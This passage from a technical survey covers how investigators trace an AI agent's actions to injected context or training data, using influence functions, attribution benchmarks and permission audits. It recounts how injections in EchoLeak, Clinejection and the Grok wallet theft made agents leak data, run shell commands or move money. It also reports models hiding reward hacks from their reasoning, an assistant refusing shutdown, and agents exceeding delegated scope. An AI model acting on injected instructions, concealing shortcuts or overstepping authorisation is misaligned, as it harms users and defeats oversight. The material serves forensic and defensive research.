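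Training can make written reasoning less informative, especially if it acts on the reasoning itself as well as on the answers. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), estimates this effect from a small training run that was not part of any production model. The model sometimes reward hacked, meaning it got a high score by exploiting the way the task was graded. The share of these hacks that it did not mention rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

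Over the same run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions increased by 26%. If those signs are proportional to the number of shortcuts, unmentioned shortcuts became about four times as common. In a comparable run in which the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which supports the view that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the decline in mentions.

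The experiment was about shortcuts, but a developer who penalised an agent for writing about instructions it found in emails might get a similar result. The agent might still follow some of those instructions but stop mentioning them. An investigator therefore needs to know how the developer trained the model before treating an omission from its written reasoning as evidence.

### What access each method needs

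| Evidence | What the investigator needs besides the recorded context and output |
|---|---|
| Average attention or AttnTrace | The model's weights and enough computing power to run it |
| AT2 | The same, and about 64,000 runs to learn the coefficients once |
| Gradients | The model's weights and the means to run a backward pass |
| Attribution graphs | The model's internal activity and usually a trained replacement for its layers |
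| Citations | Citations in the output, or permission to ask the model for them afterwards |
| Written reasoning | The original reasoning text, which a provider may withhold or summarise |

Closed models such as GPT-5 don't expose their attention weights, so Wang and colleagues gave GPT-5's context and output to Llama 3.1 8B and ran AttnTrace on Llama instead. AttnTrace found 92% of the injected passages, about the same as when it traced Llama's own outputs. Removing the five passages it identified reduced the attack's success rate from 60% to zero.

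As with CausalArmor's proxy, the attention weights show how Llama connected the output to the context, not how GPT-5 did. The two models could easily agree in this test because each injection contained the wrong answer that GPT-5 then gave. The fall in the attack success rate is stronger evidence about GPT-5 because it comes from removing the passages.

Even this workaround requires a saved copy of the original model's context, because Llama has to read the same context. An outside investigator who has only the closed model's output can't use it.

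## Influence functions and the role of training data

If two models read the same fraudulent email and pay different accounts, the difference comes from their weights, and changing only the context cannot explain it. An influence function estimates how a model's output would change if one training example had counted slightly more or less during training. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought this technique from statistics to modern machine learning.

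### The formula

Training adjusts a model's parameters $\theta$ to reduce a loss, which measures how badly the model predicts an example. For a language model, the loss on a token is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. Suppose the parameters $\hat\theta$ minimise the average loss over $n$ training examples, and we then add a small extra weight to one example, $z$. The loss on a test example changes at the rate

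$$\mathcal{I}(z, z_{\text{test}}) = -\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta)^\top \, H^{-1} \, \nabla_\theta L(z, \hat\theta).$$

The last factor is the gradient of the training loss, the direction in which the loss on $z$ rises fastest. Extra weight on $z$ moves the parameters in the opposite direction, which is why the formula has a minus sign. $H$, the Hessian, contains the second derivatives of the average loss and measures how steeply that loss rises as the parameters move away from their trained values. Multiplying by its inverse gives how far the parameters move. The gradient of the test loss then converts this movement into a change in the test loss. Deleting $z$ is equivalent to giving it an extra weight of $-1/n$, so the predicted change in the test loss is $-\mathcal{I}/n$.

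For example, suppose a model has one parameter, $\theta$, and always predicts its value. The loss on a number $z$ is $(\theta - z)^2$. If 100 training numbers average 3, then $\hat\theta = 3$. One training number is 13, and the test number is 5.

- The gradient of the training loss is $2(3 - 13) = -20$.
- The Hessian is 2, so its inverse is ½.
- The gradient of the test loss is $2(3 - 5) = -4$.
- The influence is $-(-4) \times ½ \times (-20) = -40$.

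The negative sign means that extra weight on 13 would reduce the test loss by pulling the prediction up towards 5. The formula predicts that deleting 13 will raise the loss by $40/100 = 0.4$. Retraining without it gives a prediction of 2.90 and raises the loss by 0.41. With only four training numbers, again averaging 3, the formula predicts a rise of 10 but the true rise is 24.4, because deleting a quarter of the data is too large a change for the formula to be accurate.

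In the invoice case, the test loss could be $-\log P(999 \mid C)$, where $C$ is the recorded context. Training examples with a negative influence would then be those that made the payment to 999 more probable.

### From digits to language models

Koh and Liang checked the formula on a simple classifier of handwritten digits, and its predictions closely matched the results of deleting single examples and retraining. That classifier has one best setting of its parameters, and training reaches it. But neural networks usually have many equally good settings, and developers stop training early. The Hessian is also enormous, with $10^{18}$ entries for a model with a billion parameters.

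Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied influence functions to models with up to 52 billion parameters by using an approximation called EK-FAC. It treats the layers as independent and builds each layer's part of the Hessian from much smaller matrices. They also added a constant, called damping, to the Hessian's diagonal so that it can always be inverted. With damping, the formula instead estimates how the model would respond to an example while staying close to its current parameters and outputs, which can differ from the result of retraining.

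In one example, an assistant refuses to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential passages merely shared phrases with the refusal. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passage was a scene in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, pleads with the crew to stay. Influence was usually spread over many passages. The calculations used only pretrained models, although the assistant had also been fine-tuned, and they covered only a fraction of the training data.

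*TRAK* (2023) takes another shortcut by approximating the network as a linear model, and its tests included the language models BERT and mT5. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) avoids approximating the Hessian. It repeats the training run with the same starting weights and data order, then works backwards through every update to calculate how each example's weight affected the final output. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) explains that one such calculation predicts the effect of removing any subset of the data. But it takes three to five times as much compute as training the model, and each output needs its own calculation.

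### Checking estimates by retraining

The standard check is the linear datamodeling score. Unlike in ContextCite's version, researchers remove random subsets of the training data and retrain the model each time. A score of 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) compared four methods on GPT-2, a small model, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text and retrained 400 times.

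| Method | How it treats the training run | Score |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Differentiates through every step | 0.98 |
| SOURCE | Splits the run into a few segments and approximates each | 0.39 |
| EK-FAC | Uses only the final model | 0.26 |
| TrackStar | Uses only the final model, with compressed gradients | 0.18 |

Ilyas and Engstrom report a similar score, 0.97, for MAGIC on a fine-tuned model with two billion parameters after removing 1% of the data. The score falls as they remove more.

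These results come from fine-tuning. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on web text and arithmetic, and MAGIC failed over a full run of 30,518 steps. The numbers overflowed, and even with their size limited, the scores were only 0.17 and 0.22. Over stretches of 100 steps on a larger model, the scores were 0.86 to 0.99.

Even in those short stretches, the ranking of individual blocks of text did not carry over to a run with a different random seed (the correlation was at most 0.09). The *types* of training text with the strongest effects were much more stable. *f-INE* (2025) likewise reports that influence functions and TRAK give inconsistent scores when the order of the training data changes. An example that mattered in the run that produced an agent's model can therefore have little effect if the run is repeated. *Distributional Training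 Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) proposes predicting how the data affect the whole range of models that training might produce. It also shows that influence functions arise in this setting without assuming a single best solution.

### Do they work on large models?

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that influence functions mostly don't work on these models. In one test, they fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on a few harmful examples mixed with many harmless ones, then tried to trace harmful replies to the harmful examples. When the harmful examples made up 8% of the data, three influence methods picked one of them as the most influential in 0.1% to 21% of cases. RepSim, which simply compares the model's internal representations of two texts, did so in at least 96%.

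Li and colleagues give three explanations: errors in approximating the Hessian, uncertainty about whether training has converged, and a mismatch between changes in parameters and changes in behavior. To support the third, they show that harmful and harmless fine-tuning moved the parameters equally far, although only the harmful data broke the model's safety training. This is a weak objection to the formula, because the formula accounts for the direction of the movement as well as its length. Their test also counted a method as right if it found training text of the same type as the reply, without checking whether deleting that text from the training data changed the reply.

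*First is Not Really Better Than Last* (2025) replies that Li and colleagues used default settings that average over all layers, and that a better choice of layers can improve the results. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) identify another problem, which is that the usual loss weakens the signal from facts the model has learned well. Its gradient contains the factor $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives a token, so a fact learned with 99% confidence keeps only a hundredth of its signal. Averaging over a long document dilutes the signal further. They removed this factor by using the logit of $p$, as ContextCite does, then deleted the top-ranked documents and retrained the model. The resulting drop in factual accuracy grew from 8% to 40% with TRAK's ranking, and from 30% to 46% with EK-FAC's when they also scored only the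 most influential tokens in each document.

Their tests also showed that RepSim did badly when the questions were worded differently from the training documents. Its success in the earlier study may have depended on the harmful replies resembling the harmful examples. Repetition remained a problem for influence methods using the usual loss. When the number of documents teaching each fact rose from 1 to 50, the share of those documents that TRAK found fell from about 90% to below 10%.

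Influence methods do better at finding large groups of useful examples. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used them to pick 60,000 relevant sentences for each of 15 points of grammar, leaving out sentences that directly showed the construction. In all 15 cases, retraining without these sentences reduced accuracy more than retraining without similar random ones, by a median of 12 percentage points. At a larger scale, Quirke and colleagues used MAGIC on a 7-billion-parameter model they had fine-tuned on biosecurity material. Removing the most influential tenth of the tokens raised the model's loss on a biosecurity test by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for a random tenth.

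Tracing a single fact to its training data is harder. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) found that at most 35% of the ten highest-ranked sentences mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Paris and France. Many of the others mentioned only one. An investigator can therefore trust a finding about a type of training data more than a finding that a single document caused a single payment.

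### Compared with tracing the context

| | Context attribution | Training-data attribution |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | A source that the agent read before acting | The weight of an example in training |
| Direct test | Replay the decision without the source | Retrain without the example, then replay the decision |
| Cost | One or more runs of the model for each altered context | Gradients for every training example searched, or several training runs' worth of computing for MAGIC |
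| Access | The recorded context and a way to run the model | The training data and the weights, plus the training procedure for MAGIC |
| Who can act | The company running the agent, which can remove the source or restrict the tools | The developer, who can change the data and retrain |

Retraining is realistic for a small model or a short fine-tuning run, but rarely for the full training of a commercial model. Quirke and colleagues point out that MAGIC and SOURCE need intermediate versions of the model, which the developers of open-weight models such as Llama and Qwen don't release. Outsiders can therefore use these methods only on their own fine-tuning runs.

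The choice of method also matters if a developer and a customer disagree about who is to blame. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick the method whose result supports their claim. Checking the result by retraining would guard against this, but usually only the developer can do it.

### Two causes of one payment

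In the copying variant, the agent paid account 999 because the email gave that number. If the email had given 888, the same model would presumably have paid 888. Training helps explain why the model takes account numbers from such emails at all, but not why it paid 999 in particular.

Suppose the model learned from thousands of training examples to treat the latest message about a supplier as current, and that without them it would have paid account 111 even after reading the email. Removing either the email or those training examples would then change the payment back to account 111, so each has an effect of 1 when the other is present. The two effects add up to 2 although there was only one payment, as they do for the two emails in the two-part variant.

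A Shapley calculation would split the credit equally between the email and the training, but an investigator doesn't need to split it, because showing that the email was decisive doesn't make the training less decisive. The two causes also have different remedies. Deleting the email leaves a model that will follow the instructions in the next one. Retraining protects against similar emails but leaves this one in the mailbox, where another model may read it.

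Ranking training examples by their effect on $P(999 \mid C)$ could turn up many that merely taught the model to write bank transfers. A more specific target is the email's leave-one-out score for account 999. Replacing the gradient of the test loss with the gradient of that score gives an estimate of which examples made the model rely more on the email. Sindlinger and colleagues' results give some support to this kind of contrast, since for two of their four grammatical constructions they had to compare the correct sentence with an incorrect one rather than score it alone. But if thousands of examples taught the same habit, each may have almost no influence alone, like the emails in the duplicate variant.

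### Triggers planted in training

A backdoor is a hidden behavior that an attacker plants by adding poisoned examples to the training data. The model behaves normally until it reads a trigger phrase. Suppose the outsider's email contains such a phrase, and the model obeys only emails that include it. Deleting the phrase and replaying the decision would show that the payment depended on it, but not that the poisoned examples gave these harmless-looking words their effect.

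Li and colleagues tested whether influence functions could find the training examples that create a backdoor. They fine-tuned models on instructions ending in triggers such as "sudo mode", then checked whether the top-ranked training example had the same trigger as the test prompt. With one trigger in the data, the influence methods were right in 72% to 82% of cases. With five triggers, they were right in only 16% to 43%, while RepSim, a method based on representation similarity, stayed above 95%. The test didn't check whether deleting the top-ranked examples would disable the backdoor, and its triggers were in the instruction, not in a document that an agent had retrieved.

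Context attribution could make the search easier. Once replays have isolated the trigger phrase, anyone with the training data can look for it with an ordinary text search. The text search would fail if the attacker had trained the model to respond to a style or topic instead of fixed words.

### Examples inside the prompt

An agent's prompt often includes worked examples, such as past invoices and the payments that followed. The model can learn from these examples, but they are context sources because reading them doesn't change its weights. Researchers have begun to study them with influence functions too. *LayerIF* (2025) cites *Unraveling indirect in-context learning using influence functions*.

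Influence functions can be adapted to sources in the context in two ways, which measure different effects. The first treats the worked example as training data and applies the usual formula. This estimates what would happen if the developer also trained the model on that example, which could differ from its effect in the prompt. The second gives each source in the context an adjustable weight and calculates how the decision responds to a small change in that weight. Liaw and colleagues' method does this by slightly reducing the model's attention to parts of the context. It needs no Hessian because the model's parameters stay the same.

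Like gradient scores, such an estimate can mispredict the effect of removing the worked example completely, but the investigator can check it with little compute by deleting the example and replaying the decision.

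## Influence compared with permission

Even if replays show that the outsider's email changed the account in the invoice case, whether the agent did anything wrong depends on what the user asked for. If the user wrote "pay the Acme invoice", nobody had told the agent to take account numbers from a stranger. The replays could look the same if the user had written "pay Acme, using the account in the latest email about them", but then the agent would have done as it was told.

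A source's permission to determine a target is separate from its influence on that target. Being correct is also neither necessary nor sufficient for a source to have permission.

| Where the agent got the account number | Was the source entitled to supply it? | Was it Acme's account? | What needs fixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The invoice, which gives 111 | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| The invoice, on which Acme misprinted the number | Yes | No | The invoice |
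| An outsider's email that repeats 111 | No | Yes | The agent's choice of source |
| An outsider's email that gives 999 | No | No | The agent's choice of source, and the mailbox |

Permission can also differ between parts of the same tool call. *PROVISO* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to pay an invoice to account B, when the invoice contains an instruction to pay account C. The invoice may supply the amount, but the recipient must come from the user. When the user names no account, the invoice may supply the recipient too.

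### An audit of 450 tasks

Liao and colleagues built an audit around permission for each target. They wrote 250 tasks and adapted 200 more from two benchmarks of tool use. Each task has eight removable pieces of context and three targets: the choice of tool and two argument values. For every target, they labelled each piece separately:

- **Valid:** the source is entitled to determine the target, and it supports the correct answer.
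- **Invalid:** the source is not entitled to determine the target, and it offers a competing answer.
- **Neutral:** any other piece, including an unentitled source that supports the correct answer.

In the copying variant, the invoice is Valid for the account and the fraudulent email is Invalid for the account. The same email is Neutral for the amount. An outsider's email that repeats 111 is Neutral even for the account, although an agent shouldn't rely on it.

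People do not always agree on these labels. Three outside annotators relabelled 300 of the 1,350 targets. They agreed on the exact label 67% of the time and on whether a piece was Invalid 85% of the time. Corrected for chance, these figures are 0.61 and 0.63, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The annotators' consensus matched 79% of the researchers' labels, which the main results use. The researchers had already excluded tasks with unclear goals, so investigators of a real incident might well disagree more.

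**The same statement from different sources.** Liao and colleagues tested whether models respond to a source's standing. They added one statement to a prompt and changed only the marker in front of it, which described the source as either trusted and current or untrusted and external. Some statements supported the correct answer and others competed with it. For example, in a task where a customer wanted to exchange an item, the competing statement was that the agent should cancel the order.

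Across five open models, switching the marker changed the agent's choice in 5.4% of cases with a competing statement and 1.7% of cases with a supporting one. These rates include corrections as well as new errors. With a competing statement, switching the marker from trusted to untrusted corrected 4.0% of the targets and made 1.2% wrong.

The error rates show more directly that the models gave untrusted statements less weight than trusted ones but did not ignore them. The models got 6.7% of targets wrong with no added statement, 9.5% with an untrusted competing statement and 12.2% with a trusted one. The smallest model, Qwen3-4B, was an exception and made no more errors with the untrusted statement than without it. The 12.2% is harder to interpret because the trusted statement came from a source entitled to decide, and permission alone doesn't settle which source the agent should follow when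 two entitled sources disagree.

The markers were also accurate, which makes the test easier than reading real mail, where an outsider can describe an email as trusted. The test doesn't show whether a model can identify a text's source without markers.

Liao and colleagues then compared three versions of each context: the full context, the context without one Valid piece, and the context without that piece or any of the Invalid pieces. They looked for cases in which the model was right with the first version, wrong with the second and right again with the third. The baggage case follows this pattern, with the user's authorisation as the Valid piece and the old preference for four bags as the Invalid one. The pattern occurred in 2.4% of 12,120 comparisons on four models, ranging from 0.5% to 4.1% by model.

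The 5.4% and 2.4% figures both come from a stress test, so neither estimates how often deployed agents make such mistakes. The researchers deliberately put competing text in the tasks, and for the 2.4% figure they also deleted evidence that the agent would normally have had. Deleting evidence can also leave a question without a determinate answer, in which case the model may have guessed the "correct" one.

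The error pattern doesn't show which of the Invalid pieces caused the error either, because the third version removes them all at once. Any one of them might have been enough, as in the duplicate variant, or several might have been needed together, as in the two-part variant. Liao and colleagues also calculated interaction terms, but these did not separate the effect of a source's lack of permission from the effect of its competing answer.

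### Whether the context justifies an action

She, Liang and Kang (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*, start from the proposed action and look for evidence in the context that would justify it. Their system, ProvenanceGuard, uses a language model to make three checks before an agent runs a tool that changes something:

1. **Tool:** does the tool suit the task? If a user wants to request $30 from Daniel, a tool that sends him money fails this check.
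2. **Parameters:** can each value be derived from the request or an earlier tool result? A payment of $300 fails if the user asked for $30. The value need not appear word for word, so $1,700 passes if the context mentions two months' rent at $850. The check skips text that the agent is supposed to compose, such as the body of an email.
3. **Interpretation:** does the context justify only one action? If the user says to "handle" a payment request, the agent could pay it or decline it, so ProvenanceGuard blocks the action and the agent can ask. The model that makes this check doesn't see the proposed action, which prevents it from simply finding reasons for that action.

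She and her colleagues call an action misaligned if it fails any of these conditions. They compared ProvenanceGuard with directly asking a model whether an action was misaligned, and averaged the results over 11 models.

| Measure | Direct question | ProvenanceGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned runs missed, Agent-SafetyBench (148 runs) | 44.3% | 2.1% |
| Misaligned runs missed, WorkBench (62 runs) | 32.4% | 18.7% |
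| Aligned runs stopped, Agent-SafetyBench (34 runs) | 10.9% | 14.5% |
| Successful runs stopped, WorkBench (326 runs) | 31.2% | 13.0% |

The improvement is largest on Agent-SafetyBench, where the researchers had selected cases in which the agent acted on incomplete information, the mistake that the interpretation check targets. On WorkBench, which has a wider mix of errors, ProvenanceGuard missed more misaligned runs than the direct question did with GPT-5 (7.4% against 2.3%) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (19.5% against 13.1%). Agent-SafetyBench also had only 34 aligned runs, too few for the test to rule out an increase in false alarms.

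These results concern whether the context could justify an action, not what produced it. If the agent copied 111 from an outsider's email, ProvenanceGuard can still approve the payment because the invoice supports it. That is reasonable for a system that only decides whether to let the payment through, but an investigator would miss the agent's reliance on outsiders' emails.

Justification also differs from permission, because ProvenanceGuard accepts any earlier tool result as evidence. In the copying variant, the fraudulent email is a tool result that contains the account number 999, so the number passes the parameter check. The interpretation check may still stop the payment, since the invoice would justify paying 111. But if the invoice gave no account number, the email would be the only evidence and the payment could pass all three checks. She and colleagues limit their work to settings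 without an attacker, so this is a reason not to use ProvenanceGuard for injection incidents rather than a fault in their results.

### A to-do list that an outsider can edit

Permission is hardest to judge when the user has told the agent to follow a document. Suppose a user writes "complete the to-do list in this file". The user's colleagues wrote three of the tasks. An outsider with access to the shared folder added a fourth, to pay Acme's invoice to account 999, and the agent makes the payment.

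*LivePI* (2026), a benchmark of injection attacks, includes a realistic case in which an attacker's text appears in a team's to-do list, among tasks such as checking links and drafting a status update. The AttriGuard tests left out such cases.

Replays would show that the payment depended on both the user's request and the fourth task, but not whether the user had permitted it. The permission covered the fourth task if the user delegated to the file, whatever it contained, but not if the user delegated to the colleagues who normally write the list. The request fits both readings, though few users would knowingly let a stranger direct their payments. ProvenanceGuard could find the payment justified, because the user asked the agent to carry out the list and the payment is on it.

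An investigator therefore needs to treat each task as a separate source and find out who wrote it. A taint label on the whole file could show that an outsider had contributed, but it would apply equally to the three genuine tasks.

Requests like this one are also especially vulnerable to attack. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorted requests by whether the user specified everything, let a document supply some values, or let the document choose the action. Injections succeeded far more often in the third case.

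A single clause in the user's request can determine whether an agent may act on a document. *Appreciation Teaches Unauthorized Execution* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which a user asks an agent to read some content and report on it, sometimes adding "and complete the task described in it". Qwen3.8-27B initially carried out the task in 99.4% of runs with this clause and 1.7% of runs without it.

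The researchers then let agents learn from conversations in which the user had authorised such tasks and praised the agent for completing them. After 12 of these conversations, an agent using GPT-OSS-120B carried out 53.5% of *unauthorised* tasks in new content, up from 4.7%. The agent had learned from the praise which actions the user liked, but not that they were acceptable only because the user had asked for them. When Wang and colleagues gave a Qwen agent more conversations, in which the user praised it for leaving an unrequested task alone, its rate fell from 35.8% to 5.8%. Adding the same number of conversations without such a task barely changed the rate.

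These experiments show that models can distinguish a request to read a document from a request to follow the instructions in it. They don't cover the to-do list, where the user has authorised some of the tasks in a file and an outsider has added another.

### Explicit rules or inference from the request

One view is that explicit rules should set an agent's permissions before it acts. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) proposes that every agent's access should trace back to a person through a chain of delegations. In its example, one agent reads a design document and another can change code. A malicious document can't cause a code change unless someone has separately given the coding agent access to the repository. The rule works regardless of how a model interprets the document, and an investigator can later check whether the chain existed.

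It is hard to choose rules that stop an attack but still let the agent do its work. If the to-do list often includes payments, the user will have given the agent access to payments, and a rule that only limits access won't stop the fourth task. A rule against following any instruction in a document would stop it, but would also stop the other three.

In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested this trade-off with 60 tasks that require following helpful instructions from third parties, such as a checkout page's request to log in first. Agents with defences that relied on an initial plan completed far fewer tasks, because they could not know every step in advance. Two filters that removed suspected injections reduced task completion to nearly zero.

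Even a rule that distinguishes between targets may need more detail. Yan and colleagues state that the user or the system's operator must authorise an action and its recipient, while other values may come from anything the agent reads. They class both the invoice and the outsider's email as material the agent reads. Neither document may therefore supply the account number without further authorisation if it counts as the recipient, but both may if it counts as an ordinary value. The rule would need to specify that a user who asks the agent to pay an invoice also authorises the account printed on it.

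The opposing view is that an agent can infer permission from the request and its circumstances. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, gives text in documents and tool results no authority by default, but lets users delegate authority to that text, sometimes implicitly. For example, a user who asks for a new software feature normally expects the agent to follow the project's README. Under the spec, the model should consider how much the user knows about a file and controls it, and ask before following an instruction that might be intended but could cause serious harm.

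One of OpenAI's examples closely resembles the to-do list. A user tells the assistant to follow the security instructions on a company wiki, but an attacker has added an instruction to turn off two-factor authentication. The assistant should notice that this is an odd security measure and ask the user to confirm it. A request to pay a regular supplier would look much less suspicious, so an agent might not ask.

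Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that some of these cases have no solution. Suppose a genuine request and a fraudulent one look identical to the agent, even after it has checked everything it can. It must act with the same probability, $p$, in both cases. It carries out the fraud with probability $p$ and refuses the genuine request with probability $1 - p$, so reducing one kind of error increases the other. The argument applies only when the agent can't tell the cases apart, and for the to-do list, a reliable edit history or a question to the user might let it do so.

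The experiments also show that models often infer too much permission even without an attack. In 300 scenarios, a user delegated a type of task to the agent, which then received a request outside that type. Three models carried out the request in 30% to 36% of cases. After seeing earlier requests that the delegation covered, they carried out the out-of-scope request in 7% to 25% of cases.

Stating a limit helped more. In another test, a colleague's message contained an authorised task and an unauthorised request to write to someone outside the organisation. GPT-5.2 sent the external message in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user had said that external messages needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two.

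This supports setting explicit limits on the most consequential targets and letting the agent infer the rest. For the to-do list, the user could delegate all the tasks but require approval for any payment to a new account. The software should enforce this limit, because models don't reliably follow limits that appear only in the prompt. When Liao and colleagues told five models which sources could determine an answer, the average error rate with untrusted competing statements fell from 14.9% to 9.5%, but one model did not improve.

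A written limit helps an investigator even if the agent ignored it. If the user had required approval for new accounts, the payment to 999 was unauthorised however one reads "complete the to-do list in this file".

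## Reconstructing an injection incident from the agent's log

An investigation usually starts from the damage. Acme complains that nobody has paid its invoice, the company finds a payment to account 999, and an investigator has to work back through a log in which nearly everything is routine. The investigator needs to establish:

- whether an outsider's text led to the payment or the agent made an ordinary mistake, such as misreading the invoice;
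- where the text entered, meaning which tool call brought it into the context;
- every other action it led to;
- which data, accounts and passwords those actions exposed or changed;
- whether the text, or anything derived from it, survives in the agent's memory or elsewhere;
- how sure each of these answers is.

Each answer needs its own level of confidence, because the bank's records can prove that 4,200 went to account 999 while the reason for the transfer is still a guess.

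### Incidents from 2025 and 2026

EchoLeak was a demonstration by researchers at Aim Security, who found in January 2025 that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that reads a company's mail and files, leak confidential data. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) explains how it worked. An employee asked Copilot a question, and Copilot retrieved the attacker's email along with internal documents. Copilot followed the email's instructions and wrote an answer containing an image whose web address included the confidential data. The employee's software loaded the image automatically, which sent the data to the attacker's server. Microsoft fixed the flaw in May 2025, a month before Aim published it, and knew of no case where it had been used against customers.

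In a real attack, the visible traces would have misled an investigator. The email contained an instruction not to mention it, so Copilot's answer did not cite the email, and the employee would have seen only what looked like a broken image. The request for the image went through a Microsoft Teams address, so a search for connections to unfamiliar sites could have missed it. To connect the answer with the email, an investigator would have needed a record of what Copilot retrieved before answering.

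According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), in ShadowLeak, a demonstration attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research, the agent sent the stolen data from the provider's servers. The request might therefore not appear in the user's browser or in their company's monitoring of its own computers.

Cline, a company that makes an open-source coding agent, was attacked in early 2026, and both the company and outside researchers published accounts of the attack. In December 2025, Cline had set up a workflow in which Anthropic's Claude read every new issue, such as a bug report, on Cline's GitHub page. Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue, the workflow put the issue's title directly into Claude's prompt, and Claude could run shell commands.

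Adnan Khan, a security researcher, reported the danger on 1 January and, after getting no reply, made it public on 9 February in *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026). An injected title could make Claude install a malicious package. The package could plant files in a cache shared with the workflow that published Cline's nightly releases, to steal the tokens that authorise publication. On 17 February, someone used one of these tokens to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line program. For eight hours, anyone who installed it also got OpenClaw, another agent. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) puts the number of downloads at about 4,000.

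In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Bargury (2026) traced the attack to an issue opened on 28 January. Its author closed it five minutes later and changed the title to "user error", and the issue later disappeared from GitHub. Bargury recovered the original title from GH Archive, a public archive of GitHub activity. Khan had separately noticed failures in the nightly workflow between 31 January and 3 February that suggested a poisoned cache. He thought Claude was the most obvious way in but could not confirm it.

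These records show that someone posted an injection and that someone later misused a token, but the connection between the two is a strong inference. When Khan tried the injection on a copy of the repository, Claude ran the command every time, but Bargury's timeline doesn't record what Claude did with the real issue. A log of that run, including Claude's commands, would show whether the two events were connected.

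After Khan's disclosure, Cline audited every release from the period of exposure and correctly concluded that none were unauthorised. It also told Khan that the old tokens no longer worked. But Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) explains that staff had deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry that distributes the program. The page they used to check listed no active tokens, although the exposed one still worked. Testing the exposed token itself would have revealed the mistake.

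The theft closest to the invoice case took place in May 2026. According to OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), an attacker used a Morse code message on X to trick two agents, xAI's Grok and Bankrbot, into transferring cryptocurrency worth $150,000 to $200,000. The transfer is on a public blockchain, but the message that triggered it is no longer online. The explanation that an injection led Grok to order the transfer comes from Bankrbot's team, quoted in BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*.

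Reports differ on how the wallet came to permit the transfer. BeInCrypto reports that the attacker gave the wallet a membership token that unlocked transfers, while CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reports that the attacker identified such a token in the wallet beforehand.

### How AgentTracer works back from an action

*AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates part of such an investigation. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to download a software release from a website and upload it to GitHub. Instructions on the web page lead the agent to register the attacker's access key and later to clear its working memory, while it carries on with the upload. An investigator who notices only the cleared memory has to trace the attack back to the key, because the attacker can use the key until someone revokes it.

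AgentTracer starts with the suspicious action and the agent's log:

1. **Cut the log.** AgentTracer finds tool calls that match the suspicious action and examines them from newest to oldest. For each one, it keeps only the part of the log between the call and the last user request before it. It also drops calls that failed.
2. **Build a graph.** The nodes are the user's request and the objects that tool calls returned or changed, such as emails and files. A language model reads the agent's written reasoning and extracts, for each decision, the sources behind it, the intended operation and the object it should affect. If a successful call matches, AgentTracer links each source to that object.
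3. **Compare the calls with the user's authorisation.** AgentTracer turns the request into a list of permitted steps. A knowledge base covering 11 kinds of operation adds supporting steps, so permission to send a file includes permission to find and read it. Each decision must match a permitted step in its operation, its target and any constraints, such as an amount. If it doesn't, AgentTracer marks its links as misaligned.
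4. **Trace backward.** AgentTracer follows misaligned links back from the suspicious action. If the path starts at an external source, it reports an injection, the log line where the source entered and the calls along the path. Otherwise, it does not report an injection.

In the copying variant, opening the invoice and searching the mailbox both pass the comparison because they are plausible preparation for a payment. The transfer fails because the user's request lets the invoice supply the account, and the invoice gives 111, not the account the agent used. If the agent wrote that it was using the new account from the email, the misaligned link leads to E and to the mailbox search that returned it.

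The same rules could also trace the incident to the invoice. If the agent wrote that it took the amount from the invoice and the account from the email, both are sources of the same decision, and AgentTracer marks all of a decision's links the same way. Yao and colleagues describe a path with a single starting point and don't explain how to choose between two.

A path from an external source doesn't prove an injection either. If the agent misread a genuine invoice and paid account 1111, the path would lead to the invoice. AgentTracer would report an injection if it had labelled the invoice as external, so someone still has to read the source.

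AgentTracer would probably find nothing in the steering variant. It puts `schedule_transfer` and `transfer_now` in the same class, operations that send something, so an immediate payment passes the comparison unless the user specified when to pay.

### Accuracy among 9,000 ordinary calls

Yao and colleagues tested AgentTracer on 300 logs from each of two benchmarks, AgentDyn and InjecAgent. Every log contained a successful attack. They mixed the logs with five months of ordinary activity, totaling 1,800 user requests and 9,000 tool calls.

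| Benchmark | Attacks recognised | Correct entry point | Malicious calls found | Reported calls that were malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDyn | 98.67% | 93.33% | 89.24% | 91.11% |
| InjecAgent | 96.00% | 95.00% | 91.25% | 96.00% |
| Average | 97.34% | 94.17% | 90.25% | 93.56% |

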